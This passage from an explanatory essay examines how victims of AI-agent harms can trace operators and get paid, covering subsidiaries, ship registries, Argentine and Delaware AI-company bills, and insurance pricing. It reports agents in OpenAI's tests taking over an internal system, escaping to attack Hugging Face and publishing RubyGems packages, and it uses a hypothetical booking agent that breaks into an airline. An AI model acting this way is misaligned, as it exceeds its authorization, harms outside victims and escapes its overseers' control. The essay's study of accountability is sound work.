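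Bonta's lawsuit could make OpenAI pay civil penalties, but none of that money would go to Hugging Face. Tracing an agent can therefore lead to punishment even when the victim does not want to sue, if a public authority is willing to take the case.

### Did being identified make OpenAI more careful?

OpenAI reacted much more strongly once it had linked its agents to an outside victim. On 5 July, it discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. It took that system offline and added some protections, but resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents that went on to attack Hugging Face reached the internet the next day. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. It then blocked the cybersecurity evaluation entirely and cut back its research systems' access to the outside world. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

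OpenAI did all this before anyone had sued it. Concern for its reputation, fear of lawsuits and alarm at losing control of its models could each have contributed, and the July attack was also more serious than the earlier one. The comparison is still some evidence that tracing can make an operator more careful even if no victim receives money.

By contrast, the agents that attacked RubyGems came back while nobody knew whose they were. According to Kitts and colleagues, OpenAI's agents published five more packages in late May and another 83 on 18 June. If RubyGems had been able to contact OpenAI in mid-May, it could at least have asked the company to keep its agents away.

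### The temptation to stay silent

OpenAI supplied the decisive evidence in two of the three incidents. Its disclosures have exposed it to lawsuits, but it has not announced paying any damages. If courts began to award large sums, companies in its position would have more reason to withhold such evidence.

Suppose a developer finds in its logs that its agent caused the airline's $40m outage, and there is a 10% chance that anyone else will discover this. The developer would pay $40m if it disclosed the finding, but an expected $4m if it stayed silent. Disclosure would be cheaper only if the law added a fine of more than $360m for concealment, because a 10% chance of paying $400m in total has an expected cost of $40m.

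If outsiders could discover the truth half the time, a $40m fine would be enough to deter a cover-up. Independent tracing can therefore make operators more honest, even when they hold the best evidence, by raising the risk that they are caught hiding it. Researchers such as Kitts and colleagues already provide some of that pressure, but they found OpenAI's agents partly because the agents had left the company's initials in many places on a public website.

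### How a catastrophe would differ

None of the three incidents came close to a $10bn accident. Hugging Face lost control of some data and credentials, RubyGems closed to new users for four days, and the Australian government had to investigate and repair a statistics portal. Victims of a catastrophe, and any insurers that had paid them, would have much stronger reasons to sue. Hugging Face's decision is therefore weak evidence about whether victims of a larger accident would demand compensation.

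A larger accident would also give the operator more reason to hide its role. OpenAI cooperated with Hugging Face and published a detailed report, but a hostile operator would probably delete its logs and might plant another company's name in its agents' files. Investigators would then have to rely on the kind of evidence available in the RubyGems case, where they needed four months to get an answer even though nobody seems to have tried to disguise the agents.

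The three cases also cannot show how often tracing succeeds, because people usually learn that an agent caused an incident only after someone has traced it. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of agents misbehaving. Many may have harmed nobody, but some victims may think a human hacker attacked them, or may not know that anything happened.

The incidents also did not test whether an operator could pay, since no victim is known to have sued OpenAI for damages. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had belonged to a start-up with $5m, the same comparison of credentials could have identified the start-up just as quickly. But Hugging Face would have had even less reason to sue, and the start-up could not have provided $100m worth of computing power.

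## Whether registered operators would have assets

Victims can learn from a registry which company ran an agent and still find that the company owns almost nothing. Some operators own little because they are small, but a rich operator can also set up a separate company, register its agents in that company's name and keep its money elsewhere.

### How a rich operator can become a poor defendant

Suppose the operator in the earlier example has $10bn, enough to pay for the whole disaster, and victims can always trace it. Its agents earn $60m a year, but monitoring them and paying the remaining expected damages would cost $80m, so it does better not to run them. It then moves the agents into a subsidiary with assets of $100m, and the registry entry remains accurate. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they have put into it, so the damages they can expect to pay fall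 to $1m a year. Monitoring would cost the subsidiary $30m a year and save it $500,000, so it runs the agents without monitoring and makes $59m a year, while society as a whole loses $40m.

Victims may not get even the $100m. If the parent lent the subsidiary $90m to buy its computers and secured the loan on them, the parent collects its $90m before the victims receive anything, although bankruptcy courts can sometimes rank an owner's loan below other creditors' claims. If the subsidiary rents its computing power, there may be no computers to seize.

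Lynn LoPucki, an American law professor, argued in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that such arrangements would eventually defeat the whole system of civil liability. Courts enforce judgments by taking property, so a company that has others hold its property has little to lose from a judgment. Besides subsidiaries and secured loans, LoPucki described companies that sell their future income to a separate entity or hold assets in foreign havens. Computers were making these structures cheap to run, and LoPucki expected their use to spread.

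The prediction was too strong. James J. White replied in 1998 that the accounts of large public companies showed no general move towards secured borrowing. Steven Schwarcz argued a year later that judgment-proofing, or keeping assets out of reach of court judgments, is often bad business, because lenders and suppliers also want to be repaid and charge more to deal with a company that has few assets.

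That restraint may be weaker for AI agents. A company that pays for computing power by the hour needs little credit, and a supplier that distrusts it can ask for payment in advance. If the company's agent takes down an airline's reservation system, the airline will have had no chance to ask for any protection beforehand.

### Small firms in dangerous industries

The best-known evidence that companies react to liability in this way is *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), by the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins. They studied workplace diseases, such as cancers caused by toxic substances, that can appear decades after exposure. A large company will probably still exist when the claims arrive, but a small one may have closed and paid out its assets by then.

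Ringleb and Wiggins compared American industries between 1967 and 1980, when courts were expanding liability. They used workers' exposure to hazardous substances to estimate each industry's expected liability, and found that the number of small companies had grown most where exposure was high. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20%.

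This effect is surprisingly large, and the study's design cannot fully support it. The study measured growth in the number of small companies in dangerous industries, not whether large companies were spinning off their dangerous work. That growth could have had other causes, such as new technology or cheaper subcontracting. Exposure at work is also an imperfect measure of liability, because workers' compensation schemes block many employees' lawsuits against their employers. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, especially since many small Texas oil producers left the industry once they had to post bonds.

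An AI developer could do the same without creating a subsidiary. It could stop running risky agents itself and license its model to small firms that run them. The developer's protection would depend on how far the law held it responsible for what the agents did.

### What ships show about registers

Shipping has long had the kind of system that advocates of agent registries want. Every merchant ship is supposed to have a flag state, a registered owner and a permanent identification number, and larger oil tankers must carry certificates of insurance under the conventions on oil pollution.

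Shipowners have also had a long time to learn how to limit what a claimant can take. Many put each ship in its own company, so a victim who wins a large judgment can seize that ship but not the rest of the fleet. They can choose among open registries, which compete for fees and accept ships whose owners live elsewhere. Three of these, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, together register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage. A 2003 OECD study of ship ownership found that owners could easily stay anonymous by using nominee directors and chains of companies.

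In ordinary shipping, a reputable insurer covers the single-ship company, so victims of a spill usually get paid up to the legal limits even if the company has few other assets. A court can also arrest the tanker and sell it, whereas seizing an AI agent may yield only a copy of software that the owner can replace in minutes.

Insurance has failed in the "shadow fleet", the ageing tankers that carry Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil in defiance of sanctions. By December 2025 the European Union had sanctioned almost 600 vessels linked to Russia's fleet alone. Some of these ships change names and flags repeatedly, and some fly the flag of a country whose register has no record of them. Journalists at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK and the Danish outlet Danwatch found tankers carrying insurance papers from Ro Marine, a company in Norway that had no licence to sell insurance.

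The *Pablo*, a 26-year-old tanker, exploded off Malaysia on 1 May 2023, leaving three of its 28 crew missing. It flew Gabon's flag, and its registered owner was a Marshall Islands company with no other known ship. Nobody could identify an insurer, and the burnt-out wreck was still off the coast months later. The tanker was carrying almost no cargo, but a full one could have caused a major spill. The coastal states could then have sued the registered owner, with little prospect of collecting.

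The shadow fleet is an extreme case, because it exists as a result of sanctions that drove its ships away from reputable insurers and ports. It still shows that a registry of AI agents has to check whether the owner's insurance is real, and keep checking it.

### Argentina's automated companies

Two governments have proposed new kinds of company that AI agents would run. Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 that would let companies do business through AI agents, without employees, if they put "Automated" in their names, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval.

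President Javier Milei argued for giving AI-run companies legal personhood, which lets an organisation own property and be sued, in an official statement, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026). He said that the more dangerous these companies are, the more important it is to be able to identify their assets. He would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection at all.

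Milei was answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had warned that removing an accountable human from a company's decisions would open a gap in liability. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that critics add that the threat of prosecution, which restrains human executives, does little to restrain an algorithm. Milei replied that Harari had contradicted himself by also describing bankruptcy as a kind of death that an AI would do anything to avoid. If that were so, Milei said, AI-run companies should be more cautious than human ones.

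That reply assumes that the agent cares whether its company survives and that the company's owner cannot start another. An owner who put in $100,000 could lose it, register a second company and run the same model the next day.

The bill also creates a company type that operates through a blockchain. According to The Next Web, this type still needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. But the promoter's liability to outsiders for those obligations ends once the company is properly registered. Victims of a later accident would have to rely mainly on the company's own assets, unless a human administrator had broken the law or abused their powers.

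Other parts of the reform could make it easier to keep those assets small. According to Marval, a single owner could set up any type of company, and single-owner companies could own one another, which would allow long chains of ownership. Public registries could not issue rules that restrict the law or add conditions to it, so a registry probably could not require proof of insurance before admitting an automated company unless Congress mandated it.

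iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that in August Patricia Bullrich, the government's leader in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person after all. Bullrich said there must still be someone responsible if one of these companies was behind a disaster. The bill was still in committee, its new wording was not final, and the full Senate was not due to consider it before the second week of September. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and provides for identifying their real owners.

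Bullrich's change would help victims find someone to sue. It would do less to get them paid, because the responsible person could be another company with few assets. Bullrich wanted that company to be competent to control automated systems, but a competent company could still be unable to pay for a disaster.

### Delaware's "Artificial Intelligence Company"

Delaware, the legal home of more than 2 million companies, has a more detailed plan. In June 2026, a state committee proposed a new legal entity called the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage the company during a supervised trial of up to two years. Legislators are unlikely to consider the proposal before 2027, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argued for the plan in *Fortune*. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state and would help run the scheme. Nay heads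 Norm Ai, which is building it, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*.

The text, Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would do a lot for tracing and for proving a case, and much less for payment:

| Link | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Agent | The agent must document every action it takes, and the owner must keep the records for at least two years after the trial |
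| Legal person | A public filing names the company's only owner and a registered agent in Delaware who accepts lawsuits |
| Judgment | The law presumes that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences |
| Assets | The owner must keep the company "adequately capitalized" |
| Premium | The company may buy liability insurance but does not have to |

The presumption about intent is an advance because Delaware's drafters have at least written an answer to what Diario Judicial (2026) called the most delicate legal point in Argentina's bill: the attribution of intent, responsibility and proof.

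Payment depends on how the draft defines "adequately capitalized". The company must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its business. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to it. The secretary of state would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

If the company met this test when the harm occurred, its owner would not be liable merely because the company was acting as the owner's instrument or agent. The owner would lose this protection by using the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or by letting it do business that the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield would be the incentive to take part.

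If the minimum were $1m and the company held little more, monitoring would save the owner about $5,000 a year in the $10bn example. A victim would have a good argument that $1m was never "sufficient capital" for a business that could do $10bn of damage. But a court would hear that argument only after the accident, and an owner who expected to defeat it would already have skipped the monitoring.

Another part of the draft could be much tougher on owners. It requires them to add capital whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and it lets the company's creditors enforce that duty. A $10bn judgment would leave the company far short, so the clause, read literally, would make the owner pay all of it. But a different clause frees the owner from the company's debts, including "by way of contribution", if the only reason for holding the owner liable is ownership of the company.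 The two clauses are hard to reconcile, and the legislature should settle which prevails before anyone relies on either.

Even if victims won on that point, they might recover little, because the owner can itself be a limited liability company. Applicants, too, must prove that they are adequately capitalised, but the draft sets no separate amount for them. If victims sue the owner as well, the AIC must in most cases reimburse the owner's resulting costs and losses, which leaves less for the victims.

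The owner would still be liable for its own conduct, such as careless supervision of the agent. The shield mainly blocks vicarious liability, so the airline would have to prove what the owner did wrong.

Delaware also has a financial interest in making the new company attractive. Company taxes and fees supply about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit" to the state. Argentina hopes to attract AI ventures from abroad too. Open shipping registries compete for business in much the same way. A place that required $1bn in capital would lose business to one that required $1m.

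### When a company with its own assets helps victims

Milei compares a claim against an AI company's assets with having no claim at all. The comparison is fair when nobody can find an agent's operator, and victims would then be better off with even $100,000 to claim against. Hadfield and colleagues add that businesses may refuse to deal with agents unless they can sue for breach of contract, so having a company to sue could make useful trade possible.

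An operator that registers an AI-run company is usually one that victims could have found anyway. If the operator has $10bn and would otherwise have been liable itself, registering a company with $1m leaves victims with $1m to claim against instead of $10bn. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people could evade liability by offloading it to an agent, and point out that existing tort and company law can hold someone accountable without giving agents any rights. An AI-run company therefore improves on the present situation only if its assets, its insurance or its owner's liability would cover the harm it could do.

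### Minimum capital and proof of insurance

A minimum capital requirement is simple to check, but it is an expensive way to cover a rare disaster. The operator in the example needs at least $6bn at stake before it will pay for monitoring. If holding that sum in cash cost the owner 2% a year in lost returns, the owner would lose $120m a year before paying for any monitoring, compared with $80m for full insurance and monitoring together.

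A company can also lose its capital between inspections. The Delaware draft bars payouts to the owner that would leave the company short of capital, and makes an owner who knowingly takes one repay the excess. That would not recover money lost in trading, and an agent might lose money that way very quickly.

Requiring proof of insurance for registration ties up much less money, and a registry could enforce the requirement better for agents than flag states do for ships. A ship's papers can be forged, or out of date by the time it reaches port. A registry of agents could confirm cover directly with a licensed insurer and suspend an agent's ID on the day the cover lapsed.

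The insured sum still has to bear some relation to the risk, because owners can comply with an insurance rule and leave victims short, as American taxi owners did. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York cab had run over a pedestrian. The cab belonged to a company that owned two taxis and carried the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. The man behind the company, William Carlton, allegedly had nine more like it.

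### Reaching the owners

The pedestrian asked the court to pierce the corporate veil and make Carlton pay. New York's highest court refused, holding that owning several thinly funded companies was not enough and that the legislature should raise the minimum insurance if it was too low.

Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold a company's owners liable for its debts. Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 American cases found that courts did so in about 40% of them, including 42% of contract cases but only 31% of tort cases. One might expect a higher rate in tort cases, because lenders and suppliers can investigate a company before dealing with it, while a pedestrian it injures cannot. The figures cover only disputes that reached a reported decision, so they do not give the odds for an ordinary victim. An operator planning a subsidiary could reasonably expect the veil to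 hold if it kept proper accounts and avoided fraud.

Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a firmer rule in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). When a company cannot pay the victims of its wrongs, its shareholders would owe the rest in proportion to their shares. A 1% shareholder would owe 1% of the shortfall, even if other shareholders could not pay their portions. Lenders and other contract creditors can protect themselves in advance, so they would still have no claim on shareholders.

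Suppose a rich parent owns 80% of the subsidiary with $100m, and an investor owns the other 20%. After the $10bn disaster, the parent would owe $7.92bn of the shortfall and also lose its $80m share of the subsidiary. Monitoring would save the parent $40m a year, and its share of the cost would be $24m, so it would insist on monitoring even if the investor had no money.

Owner liability has precedents in the United States. California made shareholders liable for their share of company debts until 1931. Until the 1930s, shareholders of many American banks faced "double liability": if the bank failed, they could lose their investment and have to pay a similar sum again. Richard Grossman found in 2001 that banks under this rule generally took fewer risks, although the effect disappeared in periods of severe financial distress.

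Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that shares would end up with investors whom courts could not reach, such as foreign funds or shell companies with no other assets. This is a serious problem for companies whose shares trade every day, but it matters less for a subsidiary with one parent, the form a wealthy operator would most naturally use. A parent could still sell its shares to a shell once it expected large claims. Hansmann and Kraakman anticipated such sales and would hold liable whoever owned the shares when the company first learned that large claims were likely.

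Their rule would not help when the owner has little money, such as an individual with $100,000 who sets up an AI-run company, so it could not replace insurance for small operators. Victims would also have to trace ownership past the registered company, through any companies above it, to someone with money. That has become harder in the United States. A federal law passed in 2021 required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the country, including those in Delaware.

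## Whether insurers can price and will cover agent risk

A registry can require proof of insurance only if insurers are willing to sell it. Advocates of tracing tend to assume that insurers will price and cover the risk once they know who runs an agent. The actuary Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, thinks pricing is a harder problem than liability. Li considers it settled that owners are liable for what their agents do (courts have yet to confirm much of this), but sees no settled way to price the risk. Agents leave thin records and can behave differently when given the same task twice.

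### What pricing requires

An insurer needs records of past losses, customers whose losses are mostly independent, a limit on how much any one event can cost, and a way to judge how careful each customer is. Knowing the operator's identity helps with each of these but does not fully provide any of them.

| Requirement | What identity gives the insurer | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Loss data | A claims history that stays with the firm | Incidents nobody reported, and any record of $10bn accidents |
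| Independent losses | A count of customers that use the same model | A way to stop them all failing together |
| Limited size | A named firm whose cover it can cap | Enough capital for the largest accidents |
| Observable care | Somebody to question and inspect | Knowledge of what the agents and their supervisors actually do |

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI in October 2025 against nine criteria that a Swiss Re actuary, Baruch Berliner, set out in 1982. According to CSIS, the technology failed three, struggled with five and passed one. The failures were the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the insurer's lack of information about its customers. (CSIS's own summary lists loss frequency in place of average loss.)

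The average cost is hard to estimate because similar faults have had such different costs. Air Canada's chatbot and Google's AI search summaries both presented false content as fact, but Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars, while Google faces a $110m defamation claim. A registry would add cases to the record without reducing this variation.

### One model behind many operators

An AI model shared by customers can make a risk uninsurable even when the insurer knows every customer and has estimated the average loss correctly. For example, an insurer might cover 1,000 travel firms, each with a 2% yearly chance of causing a $40m outage at an airline. The fair premium is $800,000 per firm. If the outages are independent, the insurer expects about 20 a year, and 35 would be an exceptionally bad year. Covering those 35 would take $1.4bn, or 1.75 times its total premiums.

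Now suppose half of each firm's risk comes from a flaw in the model they all use, and once in a century this flaw makes every agent fail in the same year. The fair premium hardly changes, but in that year the insurer owes $40bn, 50 times what it collected.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a formula for this. If q is here the chance of the shared failure, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

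q(1 − q)(S − I)²

as the number of customers grows, where S is a customer's expected loss if the shared failure happens and I is its expected loss if it does not. In the example, q is 1%, S is $40m and I is $400,000, so the standard deviation never falls below about $3.9m per firm, however many firms the insurer signs up. With 1,000 independent firms it would be about $177,000, and it would keep falling as more joined.

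An insurer could at least use each agent's registered profile to see which model its customers use, and limit how many firms it covers that depend on the same one. But there are only a few leading developers, so it would soon run out of other models to spread its coverage across. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

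### What insurers were selling in 2026

Many businesses' existing policies never mention AI, and insurers have been deciding whether to leave them that way. Since 1 January, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to their general liability policies. The wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy forms for the industry. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions:

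| Form | What it removes if generative AI caused the harm |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

These forms are optional. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of these filings by April. Some insurers may never use their exclusions, and AIG said it had no current plans to. But a lawyer who spoke to Jergler expects the filings to lead to wider use soon. In July, the ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for agents.

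Cyber insurers, by contrast, have more often clarified how their policies apply to agents than excluded them, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report. The insurer QBE, for instance, still covers an ordinary cyber incident if AI contributed to it. Coverage is less clear when an agent misuses access its owner gave it. For example, a company might let an agent into its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent might exploit one and expose private data. Because no hacker was involved and the agent's initial access was authorised, the event may not fit the policy's definition of an attack.

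The travel firm could face a similar problem. Its agent broke into the airline's system without permission, so the airline's cyber policy might well treat the event as an attack. Coverage under the travel firm's policy may depend on whether an agent counts as a "user", a word that CSIS says some policies may reserve for employees and contractors. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policy wording does not mention AI, which could leave claims in dispute.

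Specialist insurers offer explicit cover, but in small amounts. The table combines the limits CSIS gives for AI companies with Trout's estimates for other industries.

| Cover | Largest amount | Share of a $10bn accident |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI, per customer | $25m | 0.25% |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, per customer | $50m | 0.5% |
| OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks | $300m | 3% |
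| Largest single policies, such as those for airlines | Low billions | Part of it |
| All the policies one company can combine | At most $20bn | All of it |

The insurance industry can therefore cover a $10bn accident in a business it understands. It is far from being able to cover a loss of that size for AI, as Anthropic warned its investors. A $200bn disaster would be ten times the most insurance that Trout thinks any company can buy.

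Price is a further obstacle. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes would cost 6% to 10% of the insured sum each year, and that nobody would sell much more than $500m of it. Ordinary cyber cover costs 0.05% to 0.5%. At Trout's rates, $300m of cover would cost the hypothetical operator $18m to $30m a year, although the expected payout is only $3m. Even if the insurer halved the price for operators that monitored their agents, this operator would save at most $15m, half the cost of the monitoring.

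### Pricing an agent from its activity records

Insurers might price agent risk better if they could see what agents do. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes pricing each task separately, using the log of the agent's actions and details about the customer it works for.

Software first sorts the logged actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It scores each action for how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain its result is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. The first score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data adds no risk. Fixed rules then turn the scores, the customer's assets and the policy terms into an expected claim:

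L = p · v · (1 − r) · E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)].

Suppose the chance of a loss (p) is 1%, the attribution score (v) is 0.8, the share the customer keeps (r) is 10%, the size of the loss (S) is $500,000, the deductible (D) is $100,000 and the most the policy pays (C) is $300,000. The expected claim is then $2,160. Halving the attribution score would halve the expected claim, so poor tracing lowers the price of cover in this model, just as it does when victims often fail to find the operator.

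In the paper's test on 25,000 simulated tasks, charging every customer of a product the same price missed the expected claim by $17,700 on average, while pricing from the activity records missed it by $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. In a further simulation, the low-risk customers left, which raised the price for everyone else.

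More accurate prices alone did not reduce the worst losses, which fell only when the scores used to set prices also triggered a check before a risky action took effect. On 1,000 real records from coding agents, such checks cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. They protected as well as a panel of AI reviewers but examined only 19% of tasks, compared with the panel's 51%.

These results are encouraging for everyday losses but are weak evidence about catastrophes. After the checks, the worst 5% of losses averaged about $3,100. The losses also came from the paper's rules, not from claims an insurer had paid. Those rules use much the same information as the pricing method, so some of the method's accuracy comes from that overlap. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels that the rules produced, which supports the rules' reasoning more than their dollar amounts.

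Even with accurate pricing, the simulated insurer had to charge extra for the worst losses to stay solvent. The highest extra charge tested raised the chance that premiums would cover a period's claims and costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers then bought the insurance.

The method also works only for agents with a defined job and limited permissions, because the insurer needs comparable records. A booking agent fits that description, but if it breaks into an airline's system, it is no longer doing the job the insurer priced, and past bookings are little help in predicting what it will do next.

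### How insurers have priced other catastrophes

Insurers have had to price rare disasters with little data before. Trout compares four cases and finds that insurers do fairly well with dangers they know about, even when the odds are uncertain, but badly with dangers they have not thought of.

| Risk | Where pricing held up | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Claims took 32.4% of premiums in 2017, despite NotPetya | Claims surged in 2020 and 2021 |
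| Pandemics | Life insurers had planned for extra deaths | Business insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns |
| Nuclear accidents | Premiums implied a serious accident every 400 reactor-years, closer to the later record than an official estimate of 20,000 | No comparable shock, but policy limits kept the worst losses away from insurers |
| Terrorism | Insurers began using risk models after 2001 | They had included the cover free before the September 11 attacks, which cost them $32.5bn |

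The nuclear case is the most impressive, because insurers judged the danger better than the government's experts did. Insurers also inspect each plant and charge more for less safe ones. Their ratings broadly agree with those of the regulator and the industry's own safety institute.

The 2017 figure makes the cyber case look stronger than it is. NotPetya cost insurers about $3bn, but Merck claimed under property policies, and such losses would not appear in cyber insurance results. Trout also acknowledges that cyber insurers stayed profitable partly by excluding or capping catastrophes, so their profits do not show that they can price those losses.

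Insurers understand agent risk somewhat better since the attack on Hugging Face. They can now ask a developer what would happen if a model escaped during testing, but they still have very little evidence for estimating how likely that is. Insurers can also withdraw abruptly when they misjudge a new danger. After the September 11 attacks, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

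### Do insurers make their customers safer?

An insurer can make money if it prices risk correctly on average across its customers, even if none of them becomes more careful. To reward monitoring, it has to be able to tell which operators do it.

Optimists argue that insurers are good at pricing risk because their profits depend on it. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a short version of an influential 2012 article, argues that government regulators generally have no advantage over insurers in gathering information and are not paid for performance.

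Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draw the opposite lesson from two decades of cyber insurance. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers lacked data. Insurers judged a company's security mostly from questionnaires, which didn't show how well it had set up its protections. They avoided closer inspection for fear of losing business. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, and better security earned little or no discount.

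Insurers also struggled to learn which precautions worked. The lawyers they provided after an attack sometimes kept findings out of the record, in case the findings helped someone sue the customer. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, and to do more to reduce what their customers owe than to reduce the harm they cause. This prospect is particularly worrying for tracing, because an insurer that defends an operator has a reason to keep the operator's logs from victims.

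In 2022, Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz made a broader case against relying on insurers as regulators. One of their arguments, according to Trout, is that after an insurer pays to make a customer safer, rivals can lure that customer away. Avraham and Porat go further in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) and suggest that insurers can profit from more danger. When insurers pay ransoms, they finance more attacks, which increases demand for insurance.

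Insurance sometimes seems to reduce risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, so that a stolen password is no longer enough to get in. A study that Trout cites found that American drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30% safer. Research on pollution suggests that insurance reduced major accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse.

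Trout accepts that pricing each AI company's risk will be very hard, but replies that insurers can make a precaution a condition of cover without knowing exactly what it is worth. Trout also argues that a crude premium based on a company's size would still make it expensive to run a great many agents, even if it did not reward careful supervision. In the running example, that added expense would be useful, because society would be better off if the operator stopped running its agents altogether. But if an operator's agents are worth running and need better monitoring, the premium would not encourage that monitoring.

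On the evidence so far, Schwarcz and Wolff are more likely to be right about ordinary business insurance for agents, where insurers compete for thousands of small customers and questionnaires are cheap. Trout's best examples come from nuclear power, where a few specialists cover a few large plants and can afford to inspect them. Abraham and Schwarcz also accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses.

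### A narrow mandate for a specialised insurer

Trout's proposal is meant to reproduce those conditions. Each frontier developer would need perhaps $2bn or more of cover against named catastrophes from a financially strong insurer. The insurer could not exclude dangers such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout thinks that if a law instead made thousands of firms buy $100m policies for all kinds of AI harm, insurers would mostly collect premiums and wait for data.

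Developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would bring in no outside money or judgement. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives. Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse such large policies, the government would encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. It would also threaten to make insurers form a more expensive pool if developers did not set up the mutual.

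Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI cover and could gain if more people became enthusiastic about it. But the company did not fund the article, and a mutual with a monopoly on catastrophe cover would not obviously bring the company business.

Whether insurance leads to monitoring depends partly on the size of the policy. In the running example, an insurer liable for the first $2bn of a $10bn accident would save $10m a year in expected claims if the developer monitored its agents. A developer with another $2bn of its own at risk would also save $10m. Their combined savings of $20m would not justify spending $30m on monitoring. The policy would have to cover about $4bn for the savings to match the cost. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a specialised insurer might improve safety by paying attention to dangers that an overconfident developer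 had ignored.

Trout warns that under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer might prefer to keep the industry's safety standards low. Courts often judge a company by what its competitors do, so better precautions at one developer could make the insurer's other customers look careless. Strict liability removes this incentive because the insurer pays for the harm regardless of usual practice.

### Harm that somebody intended

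Trout concedes that none of this can deter an operator that intends to do harm, since insurance covers accidents. An insurer cannot price an event that its customer can bring about at will, and paying the damages would make the attack cheaper. Under California law, insurers are not liable for losses caused by the insured's own wilful act.

An attack by someone else can be an accident for the insured company. If a customer uses a hosted agent to attack a hospital, no policy will pay what the customer owes. The hosting company did not intend the attack, so its policy might cover a claim that it supervised the agent carelessly. The hospital's own insurance might also pay. Insurers and courts may need to know both who instructed the agent and which company ran it to decide which policy applies.

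A newer question is whether insurance covers an attack that an agent launches on its own initiative. The travel firm wanted a cheap fare and never intended a break-in, so its insurer should treat the event as an accident. But Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies presumes that the agent managing the company intended its acts and their foreseeable consequences. That would help a victim prove its case. It might also let the company's insurer refuse to pay on the grounds that the harm was deliberate, unless the policy made clear that only a human's intention counts.

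Victims who sue under existing law face a similar trade-off. Proof that a company's leaders knew their agents would break into other people's computers could justify a heavier penalty, but it could also cause the company to lose its insurance coverage. A victim who mainly wants to be paid may therefore do better to argue that the company was careless, especially if the company has few assets of its own.
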